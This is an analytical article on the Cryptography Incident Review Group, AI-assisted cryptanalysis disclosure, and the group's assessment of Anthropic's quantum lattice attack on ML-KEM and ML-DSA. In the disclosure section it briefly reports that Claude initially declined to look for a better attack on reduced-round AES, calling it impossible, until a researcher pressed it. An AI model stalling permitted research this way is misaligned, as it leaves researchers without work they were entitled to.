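Knodel saw "some irony" in news of CIRG feeding speculation about advances in cryptanalysis, since the group exists to give measured guidance about them. She wrote that people took a sign of coordination as evidence of catastrophe, when it meant that things were working as intended. She blamed AI hype and breathless commentary, and had only praise for the group ("Bravo to the CIRG").

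She is too easy on the group. Readers who saw a new body with "incident" in its name and an unexplained statement on the way were right to conclude that something had happened, but wrong to assume that it was a disaster. One more sentence on the page, saying that the group knew of no practical break in any deployed system, might have prevented a lot of this, if the members were willing to sign it. They might reasonably have worried that this would reveal that they were reviewing something. They could also have kept the site offline for another day, until the statement was ready. Nobody has said publicly whether the group wanted attention that weekend or whether Weis's post brought it too soon.

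The launch also inspired at least two parody sites. One is for CIRGRGRGRGRGRG, a review group at the end of a long chain of review groups, and its "completely hallucinated" membership includes Julius Caesar.

### Independence and the authors of the standards

"Personal capacity" means that members speak for themselves, and that their employers haven't approved what the group publishes and may not agree with it. Members still have interests, and the group's own list shows several company ties. Lyubashevsky works for IBM, Rouach is at QEDIT, a company that builds zero-knowledge products, and Thaler is a research partner at a16z, a venture capital firm with large cryptocurrency investments. Vaikuntanathan co-founded Duality Technologies and is its chief cryptographer, as MIT CSAIL's *Vinod Vaikuntanathan* confirms. He is best known for fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on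 data without decrypting it. Practical versions generally use structured lattices, so a serious attack on those lattices could affect his company's field as well as the NIST standards.

The list omits some of the members' affiliations. CIRG lists only Stanford for Dan Boneh, but a16z's profile *Dan Boneh* describes him as a senior research advisor at the firm. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Vinod Vaikuntanathan* names him as the lab's algorithms lead on the MIT side, making him the second member with a connection to IBM. 杨 calls Peikert the chief scientist of Algorand, a blockchain company, but CIRG lists only the University of Michigan for him. None of these roles is secret. The affiliations were meant to identify people, and one employer is enough for that, but the list is incomplete as a disclosure of interests.

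Lyubashevsky's position matters most for the first case, because he was on the design teams of both Kyber and Dilithium, which became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to SC World's *Vadim Lyubashevsky*, he has worked at IBM's Zurich laboratory since 2015 on making lattice cryptography efficient enough to use. IBM has a public stake too. Its 2024 announcement of the standards, reprinted as Pipeline's *IBM Algorithms Become First Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, presents both algorithms as developed by IBM with partners.

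One of his own ideas is at the center of ML-DSA. To sign a message, the signer picks a random mask *y*, derives a challenge *c* from the message and a value that depends on *y*, and computes

*z* = *y* + *cs*,

where *s* is the secret key. The mask is supposed to hide *s*, but some values of *z* near the edge of the range would reveal a little about it. If one of those comes up, the signer throws it away and starts again with a new mask. Lyubashevsky introduced this method, known as "Fiat–Shamir with aborts", in 2009. Someone who has spent that long on the details is well placed to see whether an attack on a general lattice problem carries over to the particular sizes and shapes in the standards. An outsider could easily get that wrong in either direction.

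The same history gives him a reason to hope that the answer is no. Even an honest designer who has defended a scheme for a decade may look harder for flaws in an attack than for ways to improve it. He is not the only member with something to lose. Micciancio, who supervised his doctorate, helped pioneer cryptography from structured lattices in the early 2000s, and Peikert, Lyubashevsky and Oded Regev introduced a structured version of learning with errors in 2010. These members did much to establish the area whose safety the group had to judge.

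It would be hard to find reviewers who knew the subject as well and had no such history. Even Daniel J. Bernstein, the critic of ML-KEM who writes the cr.yp.to blog, helped design rival candidates in the same NIST competition. Members also have a professional incentive to report a real attack, since a cryptographer who missed one or played it down would look foolish once somebody improved it. The group advised organizations to keep adopting the standards, but it also expected the new attack to improve and pressed NIST to standardize alternatives built on different designs.

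The statement doesn't say who did the work. It appeared in the name of the whole group and did not identify the "several of us" who had the results early, the people who estimated the attack's cost, or any member who had stepped aside. The group could easily have added a sentence on Lyubashevsky's part in the review. Without one, a reader who worries about his role can't tell whether he led the analysis, checked it or stayed out of it.

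### What the group had not published about itself

On the day of the launch, Otto noted that CIRG had not explained how it chose incidents to review, how it would publish its findings, whether it had any formal authority, or whether its work was connected to the current talk about AI. The statement of November 30 settled only the last of these. The group also had not published how it selected its members, who led it, when it was founded, who paid any costs, or what a member with a conflict of interest should do. Some of these omissions are normal for a new group, and 21 people with a one-page website may have had no funding to report.

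The lack of rules for choosing cases matters more, because the group depends on the labs for its material. If the strongest models are only at the labs, as Vaikuntanathan wrote, then the labs decide which results outsiders see and which outsiders see them. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* on December 4 that he understood that people briefed on the withheld findings had promised secrecy and risked losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. He did not say this about CIRG's members, and there is no sign that such pressure shaped the group's first statement. But a review group that wants to see the next result early has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever holds it, and CIRG had published no rule about what its members may promise in return for access.

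CIRG also has no known legal power. It cannot make a lab hand over a result or order a company to replace an algorithm, and unlike NIST, it cannot withdraw a standard. Its influence depends on the reputations of the 21 people on the list and on whether those who find a break are willing to tell them about it.

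## How a break is disclosed and what help the group offers

Someone who finds a security flaw in ordinary software can follow an established routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately sends the software's maintainer enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maintainer confirms it, then writes and releases a patch. The finder then publishes the details, usually on an agreed date, so that others can learn from the mistake and check that they have installed the fix. Many finders set a deadline, because a company may otherwise never write the patch. Google's Project Zero team normally gives vendors 90 days.

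The routine works even for old and serious bugs. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the startup AISLE found all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in the January release of OpenSSL, a library that secures a large share of internet traffic. Some had been in the code since 1998. OpenSSL's maintainers could correct them all, and everyone else only had to install the new version.

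### Why mathematics is harder to patch

A weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm affects every program that uses it, including programs without mistakes. No single maintainer can fix the weakness. Somebody has to choose a different algorithm, and then browsers, servers, phones and payment terminals all have to adopt it at roughly the same time, because two devices can connect only if they share an algorithm.

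Replacing a weakened algorithm takes years. NIST announced the retirement of SHA-1 in December 2022, 17 years after Wang's team had weakened it, and aimed to complete it by the end of 2030. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) points out that companies supplying cryptographic modules to the US government needed time to get the updated ones validated. A 90-day deadline makes little sense here because publishing then would give everyone the attack while most systems were still exposed. Waiting until everyone was ready, however, could mean keeping the attack secret for a decade. A new algorithm also does not protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

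Such a secret is also easy to spoil because the web depends on only a few public-key problems, and anyone who learns which one is vulnerable knows where to look. By comparison, hearing that OpenSSL has a bug somewhere doesn't help an attacker much, because the library is enormous. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. The article also reports that a human reached results similar to the AI model's later the same week, but it doesn't say whether that person had seen the AI's work.

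Just knowing that an attack exists could help others find it, because people are less likely to give up early if they know somebody else has succeeded. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude at first would not look for a better attack on reduced-round AES because it thought the task was impossible, and a researcher had to keep pushing it.

### Advice for the person who found the break

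CIRG offers advice on how to disclose a break. This would mainly interest whoever found it, whether an AI lab, a university researcher, or a company that has discovered a problem in its own product. A cryptographer with a purely theoretical result hardly needs this help, since posting a paper is normal. But someone who could forge elliptic-curve signatures would have no vendor to write to, and might see no choice except to tell a government or the public. The group could give that person a second opinion on whether the attack works and what it costs to run, and advise on whom to tell first, how long to wait and how much detail to publish.

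Anthropic had raised the same problem in July, writing that researchers should consider how to react if a language model found an attack with immediate real-world impact, and that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. CIRG mostly provides the academic input.

The group has not explained how this would work. CIRG's website gave an email address but no instructions for submitting a finding and no key for encrypting the message. The group had not announced how many of its 21 members would read a draft, whether they could discuss it with their employers or with governments, or what they would do if the finder decided never to publish. Software companies answer questions like these in a disclosure policy, often a page long, and someone with a dangerous result would want the answers before sending it.

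### Telling the people affected

The group also advises on communicating with the people affected by a break. A finder may understand the mathematics without knowing who those people are. According to GeekRadar, cryptographers can establish that a property no longer holds, but a software maintainer needs to know whether a product depends on that property for a particular purpose, in a version people use. The answer may have to come from the protocol's designers or from people who still support old installations, and CIRG could put the finder in touch with them. A maintainer who had just read an alarming paper might come to the group with the opposite problem, knowing the software but not the mathematics.

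GeekRadar suggests judging a notice by whether it identifies what is affected, the conditions under which the finding holds, and the people whose decisions should change. NIST did this in its SHA-1 announcement by naming the function, telling users to move to SHA-2 or SHA-3, and giving a date. Someone who uses a messaging app may only need to know that an update is coming, while an engineer who replaces equipment over several years needs the date and the name of the replacement.

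CIRG has left open whether it would warn some organizations before the public, and how it would choose them. A large cloud company with early notice could protect many people at once, but its smaller competitors and their customers would stay exposed without knowing it. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. In November, one recipient revealed the title of Anthropic's paper just by posting its hash.

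### Planning before anything breaks

The group's third kind of help is planning for cryptographic resilience, which people may want even if they haven't found a break. Resilience means that a system stays secure when one of its algorithms fails, or at least recovers quickly. A bank deciding what to buy might ask for this advice, as might a standards body deciding which algorithms to develop next. So far, the group has given both the same general recommendations, at the end of its first statement.

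It is unclear whether CIRG would also advise organizations individually. Its members have other jobs, and the group hasn't mentioned fees, staff or a limit on how many requests it could take. It called its first statement an "initial assessment" but did not commit to an update. Organizations would have to do much of the work themselves. Birch advises businesses to find out which kinds of cryptography they use and where, which 21 outside experts can't do for them.

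### The two weeks in November

The only case on record began on November 16, when Anthropic shared drafts of its lattice results with several cryptographers who later signed the group's assessment. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that a copy went to the US government on the same date. The drafts, or at least briefings on them, also reached people outside the group, including Hoskinson and, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026), Kobeissi. Anthropic has not published a full list of recipients.

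The papers and the assessment came out together on the evening of November 30, after a 14-day delay. In a software case, the vendor would have spent that time on a patch. Here there was nothing to install, but the delay let readers see the papers alongside an outside opinion that the attack was no practical threat to the standards.

Aaronson reasonably wondered why Anthropic held the paper back once the rumors started. Secrecy is supposed to keep an attack from people who might use it, but nobody could use this one, and the public was imagining something much worse. Readers of the paper would have seen within minutes that the main result was about lattices and needed a quantum computer, and quantum computing theorists like Aaronson could have begun checking it.

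The argument for waiting to publish is that a correct proof does not settle the most urgent question, which is how much the result threatens systems in use. Knodel notes that even a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications people attribute to it. The reviewers still had to estimate the resources an attack would need against the keys people use. Anthropic also tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat to widely deployed systems, as it explained in the thread that Mowshowitz quotes. If it had succeeded halfway through the review, it would have been glad that it had not published the first version.

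Checking can also be slow. Anthropic reported in July that two of its researchers, who were not cryptography experts, took nearly a month to become confident in the attack on reduced-round AES. Two weeks was not long to check four papers on lattices, and the second week included the US Thanksgiving holiday.

Waiting was reasonable on November 16 but harder to defend by November 27, when news coverage had begun and Aaronson had accurately described the result in public. Without publishing the full paper, Anthropic could have announced that it had a theoretical result on lattices, that the attack needed a quantum computer, and that details would follow on Monday. This would have given a hint to anyone trying to rediscover the attack, but nobody could have done any damage with it over a weekend.

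A publication date fixed in advance would also have helped. Anthropic sent out the drafts three days before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Nothing public suggests that the listing affected the timing of the papers, but when the finder alone decides how long a review lasts, outsiders have to trust its reasons. CIRG has not proposed a standard review period.

### HAWK and a team that could act

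HAWK's designers privately received Anthropic's attack on the scheme in June 2026, weeks before it became public. In May, HAWK had been one of nine signature candidates to advance after an 18-month evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. NIST cautioned that HAWK's security assumptions were "relatively novel" and needed to be better understood, a reservation John Preuß Mattsson quoted in the public forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

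Anthropic published the paper on July 28 and posted to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The US government and industry partners had seen advance copies. The paper came with code that recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version the designers had provided as a target for attackers, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are the versions meant for real use. The estimated number of basic operations needed to attack them fell from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, which still left both attacks far from practical (The Hacker News, 2026).

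The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could have doubled its parameters, but then it would have been too inefficient to compete. They had known about the attack since June and had helped to verify it, so the decision was somewhat less sudden than it looks.

Private review worked here because one team was responsible for HAWK, as with a software product, and could confirm the attack and act on it without any users having to replace anything. The weeks of secrecy did little harm to other people, though some may have spent time studying a candidate that its designers knew to be in trouble. Once the code was published, anybody could run it and see that the attack worked. By contrast, ML-KEM's designers cannot withdraw it from the world's browsers, and nobody can test a quantum attack on it by running the attack.

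### Chen's paper and the error in Step 9

The cryptographer Yilei Chen took the opposite route on April 10, 2024, by posting a paper to a public preprint server. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, for certain ratios between the modulus *q* and the size of the errors.

The claim was broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it covered all lattices, including unstructured ones. If it was right, a quantum computer could estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any *n*-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about *n*^4.5. Aaronson (2024) explained in *That IACR preprint* that, until then, the best factor anyone could reach in polynomial time was exponential in *n*. He added that the algorithm would not quite break the main lattice-based systems.

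Several experts separately tried to explain to the public what Chen's proposed quantum attack on LWE meant, and each included a warning. Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, began with a list of caveats, including one about his own expertise. Matthew Green, now a CIRG member, wrote in *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* that specialists in lattices and quantum algorithms were evaluating the paper and that he was not one of them. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, advised readers to be suspicious of claims about the speed of quantum algorithms that nobody can yet run.

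On April 18 Chen added a note to the paper saying that step 9 of the algorithm contained a bug he did not know how to fix, and that the claim no longer stood. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found the bug independently.

Open review caught a fatal error in eight days. Nobody had to select the two readers who found it in advance, and neither is among CIRG's 21 members. A private panel might have found the bug first and spared everyone a week of worry, or it might have lacked the right person and endorsed a wrong result. Openness carried little risk because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the algorithm, even if it had been correct. If Chen had posted a working attack on RSA in the same way, criminals would have learned the method on the same day as the people defending against it.

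| | Chen's algorithm, 2024 | HAWK attack, 2026 | Lattice papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside readers | Anyone | HAWK's designers; the US government and industry partners also had advance copies | Several future CIRG signatories, other cryptographers, the US government |
| Private review | None known | Four to eight weeks | 14 days |
| Could readers run the attack? | No | Yes, on the small test version | No |
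| What followed | Chen conceded a fatal error after eight days | The designers withdrew HAWK the next day | CIRG published its assessment with the papers |

These cases support giving theoretical results a short private review with a fixed end date, followed by full publication. During the private review, reviewers can add an estimate of what the result means in practice, which Chen's first readers lacked. Open review is still necessary, and for the lattice papers it began only on November 30. None of the three cases shows how to handle a practical break in a system that millions of people use.

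### Who else does this work

NIST already does much of this work. It runs public competitions in which researchers attack each other's designs, hosts the forum where Anthropic announced the HAWK attack, and tells US federal agencies when to stop using an algorithm. But the forum is public, so it is unsuitable for discussing an attack that has to stay secret. NIST is also a government agency assessing attacks on its own standards, so it has a stake in the result, much as some of CIRG's members do.

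The Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG) reviews cryptography for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. IRTF's *Crypto Forum Research Group* describes it as a bridge between theory and practice. Working groups designing a protocol can bring it questions, and it publishes guidance on new techniques. It would be a natural place to work out what should replace a broken algorithm. But its meetings, membership and mailing list are open to everyone, so it too would have difficulty keeping secrets.

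National cyber agencies such as CISA in the US and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handle reports of software flaws, can keep secrets, and can reach the operators of power grids and banks. Some finders will hesitate to take a mathematical break to them, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks codes, and the US government has the NSA, which does the same. Birch recalls that in 1917 British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's proposal for an alliance with Mexico, and arranged a cover story to hide from Germany that they could read its messages. A government that learns of a new break has the same temptation to keep it secret and use it. Each agency also answers to only one country, although the algorithms protect people worldwide.

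Knodel argues that the institutions for responding to cryptographic advances, including CIRG, already exist and are improving. She is right about standards and migration, but before November 2026 no well-known body offered confidential review by independent specialists from several countries before publication, as CIRG does. The group has done this once, for a result that was not urgent.

Anthropic and OpenAI went to the US government, not CIRG, about the weaknesses they withheld. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had consulted the government closely on what to make public and when (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not mention CIRG.

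## How the group assessed Anthropic's lattice results

As of December 6, 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group had published one review, its November 30 assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers. It is about a page long. The main text gives the verdict and some advice in plain language. Nearly all the numbers, including the attack's running time and a lower limit on its cost, are in three footnotes.

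### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic posted four papers on GitHub. An internal research version of Claude found the results, and AI models also wrote the accompanying machine-checked proofs, according to the project page quoted in News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). CIRG spent most of its assessment on the paper whose title had leaked that morning. The paper's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices in quasi-polynomial time, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

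Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are the structured forms of learning with errors, the problem of recovering *s* from *b* = *As* + *e*. Ring-LWE builds the table *A* from a single patterned block, and Module-LWE builds it from several. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use Module-LWE. Cryptographers had known of no attack on these problems, quantum or classical, whose running time grew so slowly with block size, and most had not expected one. Shortly before the papers came out, Constantin (2026) reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that Yael Tauman Kalai, a CIRG member, nevertheless saw no threat to today's encryption.

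CIRG refers to the algorithm as Anthropic's "claim" and does not mention whether any member checked the proof. That would have been a serious omission in 2024, as the error in Yilei Chen's paper showed, but a machine-checked proof removes most of the risk of such an error. People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the result stated in the paper. CIRG's review was most useful on the computing resources needed to attack real keys, which such a proof does not cover.

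### A quantum attack and a separate classical one

Ilanko (2026) notes in *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity* that Anthropic's attack needs the same kind of future quantum computer that the two standards are meant to withstand. CIRG added that quantum computation takes far more resources than classical computation of comparable scale. Quantum bits lose their state easily, so most of a quantum computer's work goes to correcting errors. An attack that takes 2^100 quantum operations is therefore much harder to carry out than one that takes 2^100 ordinary operations, and comparing only the exponents makes the quantum attack look easier than it is.

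A quantum computer could break older systems with far less effort. Earlier in 2026 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, discussed an estimate by the firm Oratomic that about 10,000 qubits would be enough to break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. That figure measures the size of the machine, so it can't be compared directly with a count of operations. But CIRG made the comparison in general terms, writing that existing systems could be broken with far fewer quantum resources than the new attack requires.

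Anthropic told the group that it had found no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice system. Classical attacks on structured lattices had just improved, but those attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and CIRG explained in a footnote that Anthropic's result is separate. The classical attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, whereas the running time of Anthropic's quantum attack grows far more slowly as the blocks get larger.

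Without the footnote, readers could easily have combined the two and concluded that there was a fast attack on ordinary computers, which neither company had found. The lattice papers are also unrelated to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding, as both companies confirmed on December 5.

### Which lattices the attack covers

The attack applies to module lattices over "power-of-two cyclotomic rings", the technical name for the block pattern in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two numbers describe the size of such a lattice. The degree *n* is the number of rows in each block and must be a power of two. The rank *k* is roughly the number of blocks side by side.

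ML-KEM always uses *n* = 256. The number in each version's name is *n* times *k*, so *k* is 2 in ML-KEM-512, 3 in ML-KEM-768 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024. ML-DSA also uses *n* = 256, and its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, uses a four-by-four table of blocks.

Ryan adds a third scheme, the signature system FN-DSA. It relies on a different lattice problem, NTRU, but its lattices have the same kind of structure and a small rank. CIRG does not discuss it, presumably because the group counted only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as current NIST standards. The omission matters a little, because FN-DSA comes in versions with *n* = 512 and *n* = 1,024 and gets its extra security from the larger degree, and the new attack improves on older ones as *n* grows. CIRG's argument about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which keep *n* fixed, therefore does not apply to FN-DSA, though both values of *n* are still tiny compared with the degrees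 at which Ryan expects the attack to help.

A system with the right structure is not necessarily vulnerable. Ryan notes that an attack's success also depends heavily on the modulus *q*, the size of the errors and the rank. CIRG's reference to "some versions" of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE is consistent with this.

### How the cost grows

CIRG gives the attack's running time as

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*).

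Here poly(*k*) stands for some polynomial in the rank, such as *k*^2 or 5*k*^3. The group does not specify which polynomial, and it leaves out further factors that are polynomial in the input length.

Written as a power of two, the formula is 2^(poly(*k*) · (log *n*)^2), with logarithms to base 2. For *n* = 256, the logarithm is 8, so the exponent is 64 times poly(*k*). Doubling *n* to 512 would raise the logarithm to 9 and the exponent to 81 times poly(*k*), an increase of about 27 percent. Against an attack that takes exponential time in *n*, doubling *n* would double the exponent. Enlarging the blocks would therefore add much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed. CIRG considers this the main significance of the result.

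ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, keep *n* at 256 and get their extra security from a higher *k*, which affects the attack differently. Suppose, for illustration, that poly(*k*) were 5*k*^2. The exponent would be 1,280 for ML-KEM-512, 2,880 for ML-KEM-768 and 5,120 for ML-KEM-1024. It quadruples from the smallest version to the largest, while the exponent for the older attacks only about doubles, because their cost depends on the total size *n* × *k*. In this example, the new attack would fall further behind the older ones with each larger version.

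Another invented example compares exponential growth with quasi-polynomial growth, using formulas that don't describe actual attacks. Method A takes 2^(0.3*n*) steps, and method B takes 2^(10 · (log *n*)^2) steps, again with logarithms to base 2.

| *n* | Steps for method A | Steps for method B | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^77 | 2^640 | A |
| 512 | 2^154 | 2^810 | A |
| 4,096 | 2^1,229 | 2^1,440 | A |
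| 8,192 | 2^2,458 | 2^1,690 | B |
| 65,536 | 2^19,661 | 2^2,560 | B |

At *n* = 256, B takes 2^563 times as many steps as A. B starts to need fewer steps than A when *n* is a little over 5,000, but at that point both methods need more than 2^1,500 steps, so nobody could run either.

### The cost against real keys

CIRG published a lower bound for the real attack instead of a full estimate. It wrote that even under assumptions that favor the attacker, attacking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Otto reported this as at least a 302-digit number of operations. Written out, 2^1000 has 302 digits, so the true number has more.

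By comparison, NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be at least about as hard to break as AES-128, which takes roughly 2^128 operations. If every atom in the observable universe, about 10^80 of them, had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed about 2^384 operations. Reaching 2^1000 would take about 2^616 times as many. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running time as longer than the life of the galaxy, but it would be far longer than that.

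CIRG described the scale of the attack as "galactic", a term computer scientists use for an algorithm that beats its rivals only on inputs too large to come up in practice.

The group used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. Optimizing it first was the right approach, because the first version of an algorithm is often inefficient, and an estimate based on it could make the attack look harder than it is. But CIRG did not name the models, publish the calculation or list the assumptions it considered favorable to the attacker, so outsiders cannot repeat the estimate from the statement alone. These omissions matter less here because the margin is so wide. If the models had overestimated the number of operations by a factor of 2^500, the attack would still need more than 2^500. If the result were closer to the borderline, CIRG would need to publish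 its calculation.

According to Ryan, Anthropic also concluded in its paper that its attacks are not practical for the ML-KEM and ML-DSA parameter sets. However, the floor applies only to the version of this attack that CIRG had optimized by November 30.

### Better news for unstructured lattices

Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical. CIRG added that other findings in the papers strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured-lattice cryptography. It regarded all this as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream systems of this kind can withstand quantum computers.

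How much weight a failed search for an attack deserves depends on the effort and skill that went into it. Anthropic's search for an attack on unstructured lattices deserves some weight, because the company's AI had just found a much faster quantum attack on structured lattices, which human specialists had studied for years. But CIRG did not say how long the models had worked on unstructured lattices or which approaches they had tried. It asked AI labs to share such details in future.

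Theoretical results provide a different kind of support. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone with a quantum computer who can solve randomly chosen cases of learning with errors can also solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. A designer who trusts that those hardest cases are difficult can therefore trust random keys as well. Cryptographers later proved similar theorems linking structured versions of learning with errors to problems on structured lattices. Those theorems are still true, but they offer less reassurance where the new attack applies, because a quantum computer could solve those structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

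None of this proves that unstructured lattices are secure, and they are less efficient. FrodoKEM, a well-known key-exchange design without the extra structure, has public keys of at least 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512. Aaronson recalls asking people in 2022, when NIST chose its structured designs, why they would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The reasons were presumably speed and size, which matter a lot to a company that handles billions of connections a day. Those reasons were easier to defend when the best known attacks did not exploit the structure.

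### Whether the attack will improve

CIRG considered it "reasonable to expect" improvements in the near future, but left open whether those improvements would make the NIST standards, or any other practical system built on structured lattices, easier to break. The others who assessed the results early on agreed with the group about the current situation and differed mainly in how much change they expected.

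| Assessment | Systems in use now | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| CIRG, November 30 | The new attack costs vastly more than older attacks, which are already impractical | Expects improvements soon, but does not predict whether they will affect real systems |
| Anthropic, November 30 | No practical threat | Could not extend the attack into a practical one, but has less long-term confidence in the two standards |
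| Aaronson, November 30 | No imminent danger | Expects designers to fall back on unstructured lattices |
| Ryan, December 1 | Not broken, and users need not do anything right away | Wants experts to reassess key strengths, which he expects to take weeks or months |

Anthropic became less confident in the standards because the structure turned out to be exploitable at all, which is compatible with its failure to extend the attack. That failure suggests that the next step is not easy, but it is weaker evidence about what other researchers or later models will manage now that the papers are public.

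Ryan answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks the standards. This sounds more ominous than the rest of his analysis, in which he sees no reason to believe that the attack weakens current uses of ML-KEM in practice. He also warned that rushing to replace keys or algorithms could lead to mistakes that expose more data than the attack does.

Aaronson's reading was the harshest. Before the paper came out, he wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and that systems based on them were not really post-quantum. He differs from the others partly over what "post-quantum" means. For a theorist, a quasi-polynomial attack disqualifies a scheme even if nobody can run the attack, while an engineer asks whether anyone with a quantum computer could break the keys that people use. On the evidence of November 30, someone with a quantum computer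 still could not break ML-KEM keys.

Aaronson had put it too broadly even by the theorist's standard, because the attack is quasi-polynomial only if the rank stays fixed while *n* grows. Once he had the paper, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. In it, he called the running time's exponential dependence on a polynomial of the rank the most important new information. He wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part. This brought him close to CIRG's position.

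The update also weakens his earlier warning that constants "can be and very often are improved", because the usual gradual improvement would not be enough. Eight years of work on SHA-1 reduced the exponent by 8, and Anthropic's attack on HAWK-512 reduced it by 42. Researchers would have to reduce the exponent by more than 870 to bring the lattice attack on ML-KEM-512 down to even 2^128 operations.

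But the rank is in the formula's exponent, so a single good idea can greatly reduce the number of steps. In the invented example, changing the 10 in method B to a 1 would reduce the steps needed at *n* = 256 from 2^640 to 2^64, about the number of computations that produced the SHA-1 collision in 2017. Nobody had shown that anything similar is possible for the real attack. If someone finds a better dependence on the rank, CIRG's lower bound of 2^1000 will no longer be a guide to how many steps the attack needs, and the group will have to estimate it again.

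## What the group told organizations to do

The last four paragraphs of the statement are recommendations. The Cryptography Incident Review Group addressed the first two to organizations that use encryption, the third to NIST and other standards bodies, and the fourth to AI labs. None requires anyone to switch off a system.

### Continue the transition

CIRG advised organizations not to stay with RSA for a while in response to the news on November 30 that an AI had found an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, because RSA and elliptic curves are far weaker than ML-KEM against quantum computers. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take a quantum computer about 2.6 billion, or roughly 2^31, of its most demanding basic operations. The new attack on ML-KEM-512 would take far more than 2^1000.

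Waiting also exposes data that people are sending now. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that a company can upgrade both ends of a connection next year, but whoever recorded this year's traffic will still have a copy. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this risk as a rule. Some of the data will leak if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the migration takes, and *z* is the number of years until a large quantum computer exists. A hospital that needs five years to migrate and must keep records private for 20 will have some of them exposed if the machine arrives in less than 25 years.

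Signatures are mostly different, because nobody in 2040 can impersonate a web server in a session that ended in 2026. But slides by Ekerå (2025) distinguish this short-term authentication from signatures that must stay binding for a long time, such as those on contracts. A future attacker could forge and backdate these long-term signatures.

The US government has estimated that the transition will cost $7.1 billion for federal systems outside national security. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. If NIST later replaces ML-KEM, organizations will have to redo some of that work, but much of it will still be useful because they need to find every place they use RSA and update the software there whatever the replacement is.

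### Choose the highest security level

ML-KEM comes in three sizes. One side sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends back the result, called the ciphertext.

| Version | Cipher it should be as hard to break as | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) | Total (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | AES-128 | 800 | 768 | 1,568 |
| ML-KEM-768 | AES-192 | 1,184 | 1,088 | 2,272 |
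| ML-KEM-1024 | AES-256 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 3,136 |

CIRG recommended the highest security level that each application can support. It did not give a reason, but the obvious one is safety margin. If someone finds an attack that removes 30 or 40 bits of security, ML-KEM-512 could be at risk while ML-KEM-1024 would still be infeasible to break. The larger versions also have a higher rank, which makes Anthropic's attack require much more computation. The advice would be less useful against an attack that needed only slightly more computation at higher ranks, since the largest version has a rank of only 4.

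The added overhead is small for a browser. An evaluation by PQShield (2026), a company that develops post-quantum cryptography, found that ML-KEM takes less computing time than elliptic curves, so the main overhead is the number of bytes sent. Data crosses the internet in packets of about 1,400 bytes. A browser's opening message can fit in one packet with an ML-KEM-512 key but needs two with either of the larger keys. When Chrome turned on an early version of ML-KEM-768 by default in 2024, it failed to connect to some servers that were built to handle only a single packet. Most websites now handle the second packet, and going from 768 to 1024 adds only 864 bytes to the exchange.

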